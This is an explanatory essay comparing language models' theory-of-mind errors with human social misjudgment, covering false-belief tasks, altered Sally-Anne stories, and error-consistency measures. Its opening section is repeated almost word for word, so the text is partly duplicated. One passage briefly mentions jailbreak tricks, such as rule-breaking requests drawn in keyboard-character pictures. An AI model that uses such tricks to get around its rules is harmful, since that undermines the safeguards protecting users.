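# How Language Models' Mistakes About People Compare with Human Social Misjudgment

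## How people misjudge one another and how errors can be compared

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want, feel or intend, and to predict from that what they will do. Psychologists have studied it since the late 1970s, mostly in children and adults, sometimes in other animals. More recently, researchers have put the same sorts of questions to large language models, programs that can answer questions because they have learned to continue text from enormous amounts of it. These models get many questions about people right but some wrong, as people do, so it is natural to ask whether both make mistakes in the same situations.

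The answer has some practical importance, because anyone who asks a model how a customer or colleague will react relies on what the model learned about people in training and needs some sense of which guesses to distrust. Most adults have long experience with human mistakes, but it helps them judge a model's guesses only if the model makes similar mistakes.

The best-known test of theory of mind is the false-belief task, a story in which a character believes something the reader knows is false. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced it in 1983 to find out when children come to understand other people's beliefs (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). In a common version, Sally puts a sandwich on the table and leaves the room. While she is gone, Anne moves it under the couch. The experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the sandwich when she comes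 back. The right answer is the table, because Sally did not see Anne move it. A child who answers "under the couch" has reported where the sandwich is, not where Sally thinks it is. The experimenter also asks where the sandwich really is, to check that the child followed the story. Children start to get both questions right between the ages of four and six.

### What people get wrong about each other

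Adults have little trouble with the Sally-Anne test, but they misjudge real people in several ways. They attribute behaviour to character when the situation explains it, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. In the classic study, by Edward Jones and Victor Harris (1967), readers thought essay writers held the opinions they had been assigned to defend. People also overestimate how much others share their views and choices, an error that Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House described in 1977 as the false consensus effect. Their own viewpoint also influences how they judge someone else's. Susan Birch and Paul Bloom showed in 2007 that when adults know where an object is, this knowledge biases their guess about where an uninformed person will search, which is one form of what psychologists call the curse of knowledge.

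All of these errors have a direction, so in principle one can correct for them. But *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) distinguishes bias from inaccuracy. Someone who assumes that her husband shares her opinions is being egocentric, and she will often be right, because married people tend to agree. In an experiment by Stephen Hoch, which the paper cites, spouses would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had put down their own, so removing the bias would have made their predictions worse. A model could therefore be free of a human bias and still predict people less accurately than biased humans do.

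The psychologist William Ickes pioneered the measurement of what he calls empathic accuracy, or how well people infer each other's thoughts and feelings. He films two people in conversation, then has each watch the recording and note what they remember thinking or feeling, and when. Their partner also watches and guesses what they had in mind at each of those moments. The score depends on how closely the guesses match the notes. Strangers average about 20%. Epley, in *Misunderstanding What Others Think, Believe, Feel, and Want*, quotes Ickes as putting close friends and married couples at up to 35%. In a 2011 interview with Meet Innovators, *What Are The Evolutionary Reasons For Not Having 100% Empathy?*, Ickes gave 30% for close friends, a baseline of around 5%, and an apparent ceiling near 60% that almost nobody exceeds.

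Other measures show similarly modest accuracy. Epley describes a review of experiments in which members of a group guessed how the others would rate them on traits such as intelligence or humour. Their guesses correlated at 0.55 with the group's average rating, but at only 0.13 when they guessed how each particular member had rated them. People who try to tell lies from truths are right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

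Trying to take another person's perspective does not seem to help people read that person more accurately. Eyal and colleagues first described a set of experiments to 336 people, about two thirds of whom predicted that participants would read others better if they took the other person's perspective. The researchers then ran the 25 experiments. In the first fifteen, participants judged strangers' emotions from faces, eyes or postures, or tried to identify fake smiles and lies. Those told to take the other person's perspective did slightly worse than those given no instructions, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In the next nine, participants predicted the tastes and opinions of partners or strangers, and the instruction made no difference.

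The last experiment is the most informative because it included a method that improved accuracy. One member of each of 104 couples predicted the other's answers to 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. With no preparation, predictors got an average of 4.90 answers exactly right, while guessing would give 2.85 by Epley's calculation. Predictors who first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view got 3.95, a drop of borderline statistical significance. Those who spent the five minutes asking their partner about the statements got 8.60. Confidence did not track accuracy, and the three groups believed they had 12.60, 13.48 and 14.80 answers right, respectively.

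I would not read the 4.90 as incompetence, since hitting an exact point on a seven-point scale is a harsh standard, and the correlation between predicted and real answers looks better, at 0.50. Still, people score low on this kind of judgment and have a poor sense of how low, and a model could match them without knowing much about anyone.

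## How people misjudge one another and how errors can be compared

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want, feel or intend, and to predict from that what they will do. Psychologists have studied it since the late 1970s, mostly in people and sometimes in other animals. More recently, researchers have put similar questions to large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict how it continues. The models answer many questions about people correctly but, like people, they get some wrong, which raises the question of whether models and people tend to get the same questions wrong.

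Anyone who asks a model how a customer or a colleague will react is relying on what the model learned about people during training, and needs some sense of which guesses to distrust. Most adults have a lifetime of experience with human mistakes, but that experience helps with a model only if it makes the same sort of mistakes.

The best-known test of theory of mind is the false-belief task, a story in which a character believes something that the reader knows to be wrong. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced it in 1983 to find out when children come to understand other people's beliefs (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). In a common version, Sally leaves a sandwich on the table, and Anne moves it under the couch while Sally is out of the room. The experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the sandwich when she comes back. The right answer is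 the table, because Sally did not see the move. A child who answers "under the couch" has reported where the sandwich is instead of where Sally thinks it is. The experimenter also asks where the sandwich really is, to check that the child followed the story. Children come to understand false beliefs between the ages of four and six.

### What people get wrong about each other

Adults have little trouble with the Sally-Anne test, but they still misjudge real people. They attribute behaviour to character when the situation explains it, which psychologists call the fundamental attribution error. In the classic study, by Edward Jones and Victor Harris (1967), readers credited essay writers with opinions that someone else had assigned to them. People also overestimate how many others share their views and choices, an error that Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House described in 1977 as the false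 consensus effect. Their own viewpoint also biases their judgment of other people's viewpoints. Susan Birch and Paul Bloom showed in 2007 that when adults know where an object is, this knowledge biases their guess about where an uninformed person will search, which is one form of the curse of knowledge.

All of these errors have a direction, so in principle one can correct for them. But a biased judgment can still be accurate, as *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) points out. Someone who assumes that her husband shares her opinions is being egocentric, but she will often be right, because married people tend to agree. In an experiment by Stephen Hoch that the paper cites, spouses would have predicted each other's preferences better if they had put down their own, so reducing their bias could have made their predictions worse. A model could therefore be free of a human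 bias and still predict people less accurately than biased humans do.

The psychologist William Ickes pioneered the measurement of what he calls empathic accuracy. He films two people in conversation, then has each watch the recording and note every moment at which they remember having a particular thought or feeling, and what it was. Their partner also watches and guesses what they had in mind at each of those moments. The score reflects how closely the guesses match the notes. Strangers average about 20%. Epley's *Misunderstanding What Others Think, Believe, Feel, and Want* quotes Ickes as putting close friends and married couples at up to 35%. In a 2011 interview with Meet Innovators, *What Are The Evolutionary Reasons For Not Having 100% Empathy?*, Ickes gave 30% for close friends, a baseline of around 5%, and an apparent ceiling near 60%.

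People do only modestly well on other measures too. Epley describes a review of experiments in which members of a group guessed how the others would rate them on traits such as intelligence or humour. Their guesses correlated at a respectable 0.55 with the group's average rating, but their guesses about which member thought what correlated at only 0.13 with the actual ratings. People who try to tell lies from truths are right 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

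Trying to take another person's perspective does not seem to help people judge that person more accurately. Eyal and colleagues described their tests to 336 people, about two thirds of whom predicted that participants would read others better if they took the other person's perspective. The 25 experiments did not support this prediction. In the first fifteen, participants judged strangers' emotions from faces, eyes or postures, or tried to spot fake smiles and lies. Participants told to take the other person's perspective did slightly worse than those who were not, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. In the next nine, participants mostly predicted the tastes and opinions of partners or strangers, and the instruction made no difference on average.

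The last experiment is the most informative because it included a method that improved accuracy. One member of each of 104 couples predicted the other's answers to 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Predictors who used whatever strategy they liked got an average of 4.90 answers exactly right, compared with about 2.85 expected from random guessing. Those who first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life, as if they were the partner, got 3.95, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. Those who spent the five minutes asking their partner about the statements got 8.60. Confidence barely followed accuracy, as the three groups believed they had 12.60, 13.48 and 14.80 answers right, respectively.

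Predicting the exact point on a seven-point scale is a strict test. Accuracy looks better when measured by the correlation between predicted and real answers, which was 0.50 even for the couples who used their own strategy. Still, people do poorly at this kind of judgment and have a poor sense of how poorly they do. A model could match them without having much insight into anyone.

### Equal scores, different understanding

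Suppose a model and a group of adults each get 80 of 100 questions about people right. The shared score doesn't show whether they missed the same 20 questions or how they arrived at their right answers.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) illustrate the second gap with the mirror test in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*. An experimenter puts a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and shows it a mirror. If the child or animal reaches for its own forehead rather than the reflection, the experimenter concludes that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever its sensors detect a red dot. The robot would pass the test, but this wouldn't show that it recognises itself or that the test is useless for children.

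A model can also answer a question about a false-belief story correctly even if the character's belief played no part in the answer. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, the model may say that Anne will look in the kitchen simply because forks are usually there.

Hu and colleagues use such cases to separate two questions that people conflate when they ask whether a model "has" theory of mind. The first is whether the model, given the same observed behaviour, attributes the same mental state that a person would. The second is whether it reaches that attribution by the same computation. They think this distinction explains much of the disagreement in the field, because most of the positive evidence is about matching behaviour and most of the negative evidence is about computation, so both can be correct. They favour the second question because nobody can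 list all the social situations in which theory of mind matters, just as nobody could check multiplication by going through every pair of numbers. A lookup table that gains a new entry after each failure will score better and better without learning to multiply, and they worry that developers improve commercial models in a similar way, by training on the published test items that the models failed.

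Psychologists disagree about how people compute their judgments of one another. People may use something like a theory of how beliefs and desires produce actions to infer the beliefs and desires behind an action. They may instead simulate the other person with their own decision-making, or judge more directly from visible features. Hu and colleagues list all of these as current proposals, so there is no agreed account of human computation to compare a model's with. For someone who only wants forecasts, matching behaviour may be all that matters, at least while new situations resemble the tested ones. Once new situations differ, the computation matters too, and it is hard to predict when that will happen.

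Failures on false-belief tests need to be interpreted as cautiously as successes. A story with an extra twist is harder to keep track of, and Hu and colleagues note that human participants also do worse on altered false-belief stories, though not as badly as models did. A wrong answer can come from losing track of the story or not knowing some physical fact, even when the person or model understands beliefs.

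In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) set out a condition that a test must meet for right answers to show understanding. They note that an exam samples only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject, yet teachers trust it because people misunderstand things in a small number of orderly ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions expose the mistake.

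The formal version goes like this. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation is a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \{0,1\}$ that marks each string as valid or not, and $f^*$ is the correct one. Let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be the set of interpretations that people actually hold. A keystone is a smallest set of questions $S$ such that any $f$ in $\mathcal{F}_h$ that agrees with $f^*$ on all of $S$ must be $f^*$. In plain words, no human who passes can have misunderstood. But the guarantee covers only $\mathcal{F}_h$. If models can hold interpretations outside that set, one of them might agree with $f^*$ on every keystone question and go wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages, and conclude that a test made for people is valid for models if models interpret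 concepts in the same set of ways. (Strictly, it would be enough for every interpretation open to a model to be one that people also hold.)

The false-belief task was a good test for four-year-olds because a child who passes has few other ways of misunderstanding belief, whereas a model that passes may still misunderstand it in many ways.

Language models can define a concept correctly and still fail to apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. When the models had to create or edit an example of a concept they had defined correctly, they failed about 40% of the time. When they had to judge whether a given example fitted such a concept, they were wrong roughly 27% of the time,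 which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where random guessing scores 1.

The argument's weakness is its assumption that people who can define a concept can also use it. This rests on examples that look too easy for a person to miss, and no group of people took the same test. The assumption seems safe for haiku but less so for psychological biases. One task was to judge whether posts from a Reddit forum called "AmIOverreacting" showed a given bias, and many students who can define the sunk cost fallacy might get that wrong too. The rates also come from an older generation of models, but the condition on tests does not depend on them and holds for any model, including one that scores 100%.

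### Humanlike, brittle and alien errors

We can call a model's error humanlike if it goes in the same direction as people's errors and falls on the same items. A model that leaned towards "under the couch" in just those stories where adults do too would be making a humanlike error. An error is brittle if it appears when someone changes a question in a way that people handle easily. For example, a model might answer correctly about Sally until the story gives her a window through which she can watch Anne. An error is alien if it is stable and repeatable but follows a pattern that people do not show. A model might, for instance, assume in every story that the character mentioned last knows everything, however the experimenter words it. One model can make all three kinds of error, and probably will on different tasks.

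In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that human errors cluster at the edge of what someone knows, get worse with tiredness, and tend to come with an admission of ignorance. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong, for example, will probably get the next one wrong too. Language models, they argue, make mistakes seemingly at random across all subjects, with no drop in confidence. This worries them because society's defences against error, such as double-entry bookkeeping and courts of appeal, were built for the kinds of mistakes humans make.

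Their essay argues from examples and contains no measurements. They concede that people answering opinion polls, like models, change their answers when the wording changes, and that some of the tricks that get a model to break its rules are ordinary social engineering, like pretending to be someone else. Other tricks would fool no human, such as spelling out a dangerous request in pictures made of keyboard characters. Errors at "seemingly random times" are closer to brittle than to alien as defined above. A user who has found a stable alien pattern can correct for it, but may need to recheck a brittle model for each new wording.

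The argument that language models' theory of mind is brittle goes back to 2023, when Tomer Ullman made small changes to false-belief stories and found that GPT-3.5 often failed them. Keller and Eisenmann review the dispute that followed, including work that traced many of the failures to gaps in knowledge about the physical world rather than trouble reasoning about beliefs.

The most direct recent evidence that models make humanlike errors comes from *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026), which tested 142 people and 46 language models on short everyday scenarios with two possible completions. In one, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets warmer or colder. Nearly everyone gets this right. In another, the soup is on the table when Ali turns on the stove, so "colder" is the better answer, but people and models often miss it. Human accuracy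 averaged only 71%. Inattention does not explain this well, since a second group of 70 people tended to repeat their errors when they saw the missed questions again. Across question types, the accuracy of the best-matching model, Gemma 4 12B, correlated with human accuracy at 0.89.

Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people also do a lot of pattern matching, so a model's sensitivity to irrelevant details doesn't prove that it reasons differently from people. This conclusion applies to judgments about people only to a limited extent, for two reasons. The scenarios test knowledge of objects, directions and causes, and hardly any require reasoning about what someone thinks or feels. Also, the model that most closely matched people was right only 61% of the time. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1, at 87% and 90%, were more accurate than the human participants but resembled them less. If this pattern holds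 more widely, humanlike error may be a stage that models pass through as they become more accurate. Part of the effect could also be arithmetic, because a model that rarely errs has few errors that could match people's.

### Measuring whether two judges share their errors

Whether errors fall on the same items is something one can count. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency, which borrows Cohen's kappa from the study of agreement between human raters. The idea is to see how often two judges are right together or wrong together, and then to discount the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce:

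$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

If the judges' accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are independent, they will agree on a share $p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$ of the items. Two judges who are each 80% correct will by chance both be right on $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$ of items and both be wrong on $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$, so their expected agreement is 68%. If they actually agree on 90%, $\kappa = (0.90 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68)$, or about 0.69.

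The same pair of accuracies is compatible with very different values. Here are some possibilities for 100 items, with each judge missing 20:

| How the errors fall | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Agreement | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors in common | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | −0.25 |
| Independent | 64 | 32 | 4 | 68% | 0 |
| The worked example | 75 | 10 | 15 | 90% | 0.69 |
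| Identical errors | 80 | 0 | 20 | 100% | 1 |

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) offers an intuitive way to interpret kappa. If one judge copies the other's result on some share of the items and answers independently on the rest, and the two are equally accurate, kappa equals the copied share. A kappa of 0.69 is therefore what we would expect if one judge copied the other on 69% of items.

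Klein and colleagues also show that kappa has limits, which are a real problem for strong models. If both judges are perfect, kappa is undefined. If exactly one is perfect, it is zero, however accurate the other is. When neither is perfect, a gap in accuracy limits how high kappa can be. For example, if people are right on 80% of items, a model is right on 95%, and every one of the model's mistakes is also a human mistake, they agree on 85% of items. The agreement expected by chance is 77%, so kappa is only 0.35. A low kappa for a very accurate model may therefore reflect only its accuracy. To avoid this problem, Klein and colleagues suggest using items that people get wrong about half the time.

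Small samples are the other problem, because even with 400 items, the 95% confidence interval in their simulations spans about 0.2. Sets of false-belief stories are often much smaller. One well-known set, by Michal Kosinski, has 40.

The natural comparison for a model's kappa is the kappa between two people, which varies widely. The figures so far come mostly from vision. With pictures that combined the shape of one object and the texture of another, Geirhos and colleagues found a kappa of 0.331 between people and 0.068 between people and a standard image-recognition network of the time. Newer vision models score higher. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values from 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people. In *HumanVQA* (2026), where people and models answered questions about pictures, the best models reached about 0.4 with the human consensus. The kappa between one participant and the rest was 0.63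 and 0.51 in two of the viewing conditions, but only 0.37 and 0.39 in the brief ones. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how observers group visual elements, pairs of people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81, with a mean of 0.489. A kappa of 0.4 can therefore be close to the level of agreement between people or well below it, depending on the task and the people tested.

A high kappa also does not prove that people and a model share a strategy. Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for this, because different methods can fail on the same hard items. Kappa also records only whether answers are right or wrong, so if people overestimate something and a model underestimates it on the same items, kappa counts that as agreement. Calling an error humanlike therefore requires checking its direction separately.

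### A model's own answer and its prediction of people's answers

Researchers can ask a model any of these questions in two different ways. They can ask the question itself, which gives the model's direct answer, or they can ask what most people would say, or what share of them would choose each option, which gives its predicted human answer. Studdiford and Lupyan scored direct answers, and so do most false-belief tests, in which the model takes the place of the child being tested.

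A model can answer a question correctly, or make the same mistake people make, and still be wrong about what mistakes people make. In the example of the soup on the table, a model that picks "colder" has answered better than many people do. If it then predicts that nearly everyone will pick "colder", it is wrong about people. That error would be related to false consensus or the curse of knowledge. Another model might pick "warmer", as many participants did, and so simulate them fairly well, yet be unable to describe accurately what people get wrong.

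The standard of correctness also changes, because a direct answer has to fit the facts of the story, while a predicted human answer has to fit what people said. If 60% of people chose the wrong option, the correct prediction is that 60% would choose it.

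## False-belief stories with one detail changed

By mid-2023, GPT-4 could solve most standard false-belief stories. Researchers have argued ever since about what happens when a changed detail, such as a glass container in place of an opaque one, leaves the character with no reason to be mistaken.

The argument started with *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), which tested 11 language models on 40 tasks. In half of them, a container is mislabeled, and the character reads the label without looking inside. In the other half, someone moves an object while the character is away, as in the Sally-Anne story. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the stories in August 2021, so they are unlikely to have been in the models' training data. The first version of the paper, from February 2023, had only stories in which the character ends up with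 a false belief. The November 2022 version of GPT-3.5 solved 90% of them, and Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning language.

### Ullman's changes and Kosinski's controls

The reply came within weeks. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took two of Kosinski's stories and changed each of them in four ways. Here is one of the stories in both versions, slightly reworded:

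| Original | With a transparent bag |
|---|---|
| A bag is full of popcorn and has no chocolate in it, but its label reads "chocolate". Sam comes across the bag for the first time. She cannot see the contents. She reads the label. | A bag is full of popcorn and has no chocolate in it. The bag is clear plastic, so the contents are visible. Its label reads "chocolate". Sam comes across the bag for the first time. She reads the label. |

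The model then had to continue a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag. For the original, GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%, which is right, because Sam has only the label to go on. For the transparent bag it still gave "chocolate" 95%, although Sam can see the popcorn. The other changes had much the same effect:

| Change to the story | Probability of the false-belief answer |
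|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her to ignore the label | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| A cat moves from a glass chest to a clear plastic box while John is out | 94% |
| The cat sits on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Mark phones John to say that he is going to move the cat | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

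These figures depend on how the question ends. When GPT-3.5 had to complete a sentence about what Sam, delighted with her find, loves eating, it was more likely to answer "popcorn" than "chocolate" for the transparent bag, by 58% to 36%. An earlier version of the paper had reported a failure here too, which Ullman traced to a stray double space in the prompt that made "chocolate" the likelier answer. No person would answer differently because of a double space, so this is a very clear case of a brittle error.

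Ullman argued that a few failures like these should outweigh a high average, because someone who can work out what others believe should still be able to do so when the bag is transparent. Kosinski objected that eight altered stories, built from two of the 40 tasks, could not show how often a model fails. He also compared the transparent containers to an intelligence-test item that poor children failed because they did not know the word "regatta". GPT-3.5 might have failed because it did not understand transparency, in which case its failure would be weak evidence of how well it understands beliefs.

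*Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, May 2023) largely answered the first of these objections by systematically applying Ullman's changes to Kosinski's stories. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its owner.) GPT-4 answered 97.5% of the belief questions correctly on the original moved-object stories, but none when the containers were transparent or when the object sat on them. An older model, davinci-002, scored 66.7% and 71.4% on those two changes, although it did worse than GPT-4 on the original stories. On the labelled-container stories with a transparent container, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered 18.8% of the questions correctly.

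Guessing between two possible answers would give 50%, so scores of 0% and 18.8% mean that the models favoured the wrong answer rather than choosing at random. Shapira and colleagues got similar results when they generated the answers again. They offer two guesses about why. People seldom write down the obvious, such as that a character who sees popcorn believes it is popcorn, so a model trained on their writing may have learned to expect a surprise. Training models to be helpful may also have taught them to assume that every detail in a question matters, including a label the character doesn't need to read.

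Kosinski revised the tasks during 2023, adding controls that made the final version a strict test. He paired each false-belief story with three in which the character has a true belief, then made a reversed version of all four by swapping the two contents or locations. Each of the eight stories had two prompts, and a model had to get all 16 right to solve the task. A model that always predicts a false belief would solve no tasks. GPT-3.5's score fell from 90% to 20%, partly because Kosinski had also rewritten some of the stories. GPT-4's fell from 95% to 75%, about the level of six-year-olds on ordinary false-belief tests. GPT-4 solved 90% of the labelled-container tasks and 60% of the moved-object tasks. When Kosinski gave it one story a sentence at a time, its prediction of Sam's belief changed from "popcorn" to "chocolate" as it received the details about the label and Sam not having looked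 inside.

Kosinski's labelled-container controls state outright whatever keeps the character from being wrong. Sam opens the bag and looks inside, or a cousin phones to tell her about the popcorn, or the label is correct. With a transparent bag, the reader has to work out that Sam sees the popcorn and what follows from her seeing it. This difference may explain how GPT-4 could pass the controls and still fail with transparent containers.

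### Which inference was missing

Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, tried to find the exact step where the models went wrong. They stated one more piece of the missing inference at a time and checked when the answers improved. They used 14 stories about a labelled, transparent container and gave the model each version 20 times. In one story, the container holds ice cream but is labelled "jam". Anna reads the label and is delighted with her find, and the model has to choose whether she loves eating ice cream or jam.

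| Wording of the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 22% | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 19% | 20% |
| She looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She reads the label, looks, and recognizes what the label says | not tested | 27% |
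| She reads the label, looks, and visualizes what is inside | not tested | 56% |
| She reads the label, looks, and recognizes what is inside | 54% | 90% |

Explaining in the story what "transparent" means made no difference. This counts against Kosinski's regatta explanation, at least for GPT-4, because a model that failed only because it lacked that knowledge should have improved when the story supplied it. It doesn't prove that GPT-4 understood the word. Mentioning that Anna looks at the container doubled GPT-4's score but left it below chance. The score rose much more when the story said that she recognizes what is inside.

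Pi and colleagues later added the "recognizes what the label says" and "visualizes" versions to check for less interesting explanations of that jump. The extra sentence puts more words between the label and the question, which might have weakened the label's influence, but the version about recognizing the label is almost identical and only reached 27%. The word "recognizes" might also have prompted the model to consider Anna's point of view, because it refers to something in her mind. "Visualizes" does too, and it helped a good deal, but GPT-4 still got 44% of those answers wrong. The jump cannot be a random effect of changing the wording, since it appeared in nearly all of the 14 stories.

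The results also make it hard to argue that GPT-4 was only matching each story to the famous ones in its training data, because the version it solved is no more similar to those than the versions it failed.

However, telling GPT-4 that Anna recognizes what is inside nearly gives it the answer, because anyone who recognizes ice cream knows that it is ice cream. The model only had to give this knowledge more weight than the label and connect it with her delight. The 90% result therefore shows that the model could use a statement about what a character knows, while the 20% and 40% results show that it mostly failed to infer what she knows from what she can see.

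Researchers disagree about whether this is a failure of theory of mind. Keller and Eisenmann, as mentioned earlier, attribute it to gaps in physical knowledge. Pi and colleagues think the step from looking at a transparent container to recognizing what it holds is arguably a crucial part of theory of mind, and their results support them. Adding to the story that anyone can see inside did not improve GPT-4's score, while adding a statement about the character's mental state raised it by 50 percentage points. A child who knew that glass is see-through but did not realise that other people find out what is behind it by looking would be missing something about minds.

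### New stories for the models of 2025

The models in these studies are now old, and Ullman's stories have been public long enough that later models may have trained on them. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, therefore wrote a new story for each of the changes. They tested four reasoning models, GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 3 mini, and also tested Claude with its reasoning switched off. They report scores for seven changes, with one story and two questions for each, or 14 questions in total. A model earned a full point if its answer and reasoning were both right, and half a point if the reasoning came close or the model corrected itself when asked to explain.

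| Model | Five other changes (10 points) | Moved object, transparent containers (2 points) | Moved object, "on" instead of "in" (2 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning on | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 3 mini | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 8.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude, reasoning off | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The reasoning models solved most of the tasks that GPT-3.5 had failed, including one with a labelled box made of see-through cardboard. Claude did better with reasoning on, and one answer it gave with reasoning off suggests why. In that story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, labels it "nike shoes" himself, and then reads the label. Claude answered that he now believes the box contains shoes, because the label would override his memory. When the researchers asked why, it reversed its answer and pointed out that Jake had put the toys there and written the label. De Haan and colleagues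 conclude that the model was already able to reach the right answer but did not do so reliably, and that reasoning makes it more reliable without adding a new ability.

Nearly all the models failed the two moved-object stories. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Adu then comes back into the room, where the flower is in plain view. Claude's summary of its reasoning lists the events correctly but still labels the story a "classic false belief task" and concludes that Adu will look on the chest. In the other story, which uses transparent containers, Adu leaves the flower in a plastic bag of water and Lin moves it to an aquarium. Only GPT-5 got any credit for this second story.

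De Haan and colleagues think that these changes look trivial to us only because we picture the scene without noticing. A model that works in words has to derive, in several steps, that a flower lying on a suitcase is visible to anyone who walks in. They find some support in a different test, in which a boy cleaning the kitchen spills flour everywhere just before his father comes in and remarks on how clean everything is. Claude and Grok 3 mini both considered sarcasm, then decided that the father had not yet noticed the mess. As with the flower, the models wrongly assumed that a character was unaware of something in plain view.

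Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. The models solved the story about the see-through shoe box, which mentions that you can see what is inside, but the stories about the flower contain no such remark. Perhaps by 2025 it was enough to tell a model that something was visible, as it had not been for GPT-4 in 2023, but models still did not work this out when the story didn't say so.

The wording of the stories may also partly explain the errors. In Ullman's version of the "on" story, John looks around the room, but de Haan and colleagues left this sentence out. Their story still includes the statement that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away. Asking where someone will look for a flower also suggests that he hasn't seen it. A careful human reader could answer "on the chest" and defend it, but de Haan and colleagues did not test the stories on people. With only one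 story for each change, a clumsy sentence can account for a whole column of zeros. Stronger models have since replaced all the ones tested, and they may well no longer make these two errors.

### Whether people fail the same stories

Calling these errors brittle assumes that people handle the changes easily, which Ullman more or less took for granted. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. People and models both scored close to perfect on ordinary false-belief stories. The researchers then gave versions of Ullman's altered stories to GPT models, which did poorly, and to 757 people, who "also failed on half of these perturbations". According to Pi and colleagues, making the labelled container transparent was among the changes that people found hard.

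Strachan and colleagues do not settle on a cause. People and models may both have followed the familiar script of such stories without adjusting the character's belief to fit the changed detail, or both may have overlooked the physics of a transparent container. People filling in an online questionnaire may also skim, and a story with a misleading label looks like a trick question with a known answer. The altered stories are harder for people than the word "trivial" in Ullman's title implies. Some of the errors that researchers took as proof that models lack theory of mind may be humanlike.

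Adults who misjudge a belief tend to err toward reality, consistent with the curse of knowledge, while GPT-4 erred toward attributing a false belief. But the direction of the error depends partly on the story. If Sally's belief is false, the only possible mistake is to name the place where the object really is. If the container is transparent, the character's belief matches reality, and the only possible mistake is to attribute a false belief to her. People who failed Ullman's altered stories by picking the other object or location therefore erred in the same direction as the models. A fair comparison would give both kinds of story to the same people and models.

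For models, such figures exist. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results by Hyunwoo Kim and others (2025) on a large set of stories modelled on the Sally-Anne test, which include both true and false beliefs. Here are some of the scores, for models of 2024 and early 2025:

| Model | Correct on false-belief stories | Correct on true-belief stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5% | 80.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 44.5% | 70% |
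| DeepSeek-R1 | 77% | 59.5% |
| o1, high effort | 97% | 49% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5% | 65.5% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5% | 28.5% |

GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which answer without a long chain of thought, mostly erred by attributing true beliefs to characters who had false ones. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini erred in the other direction, and this tendency grew stronger in o3-mini the longer it reasoned. However, longer reasoning made o1 slightly better on true beliefs, and the reasoning model QwQ erred in the same direction as GPT-4o. GPT-4o and o3-mini at high effort make nearly opposite mistakes, yet their average scores across both kinds of story are similar, at about 60% and 64%.

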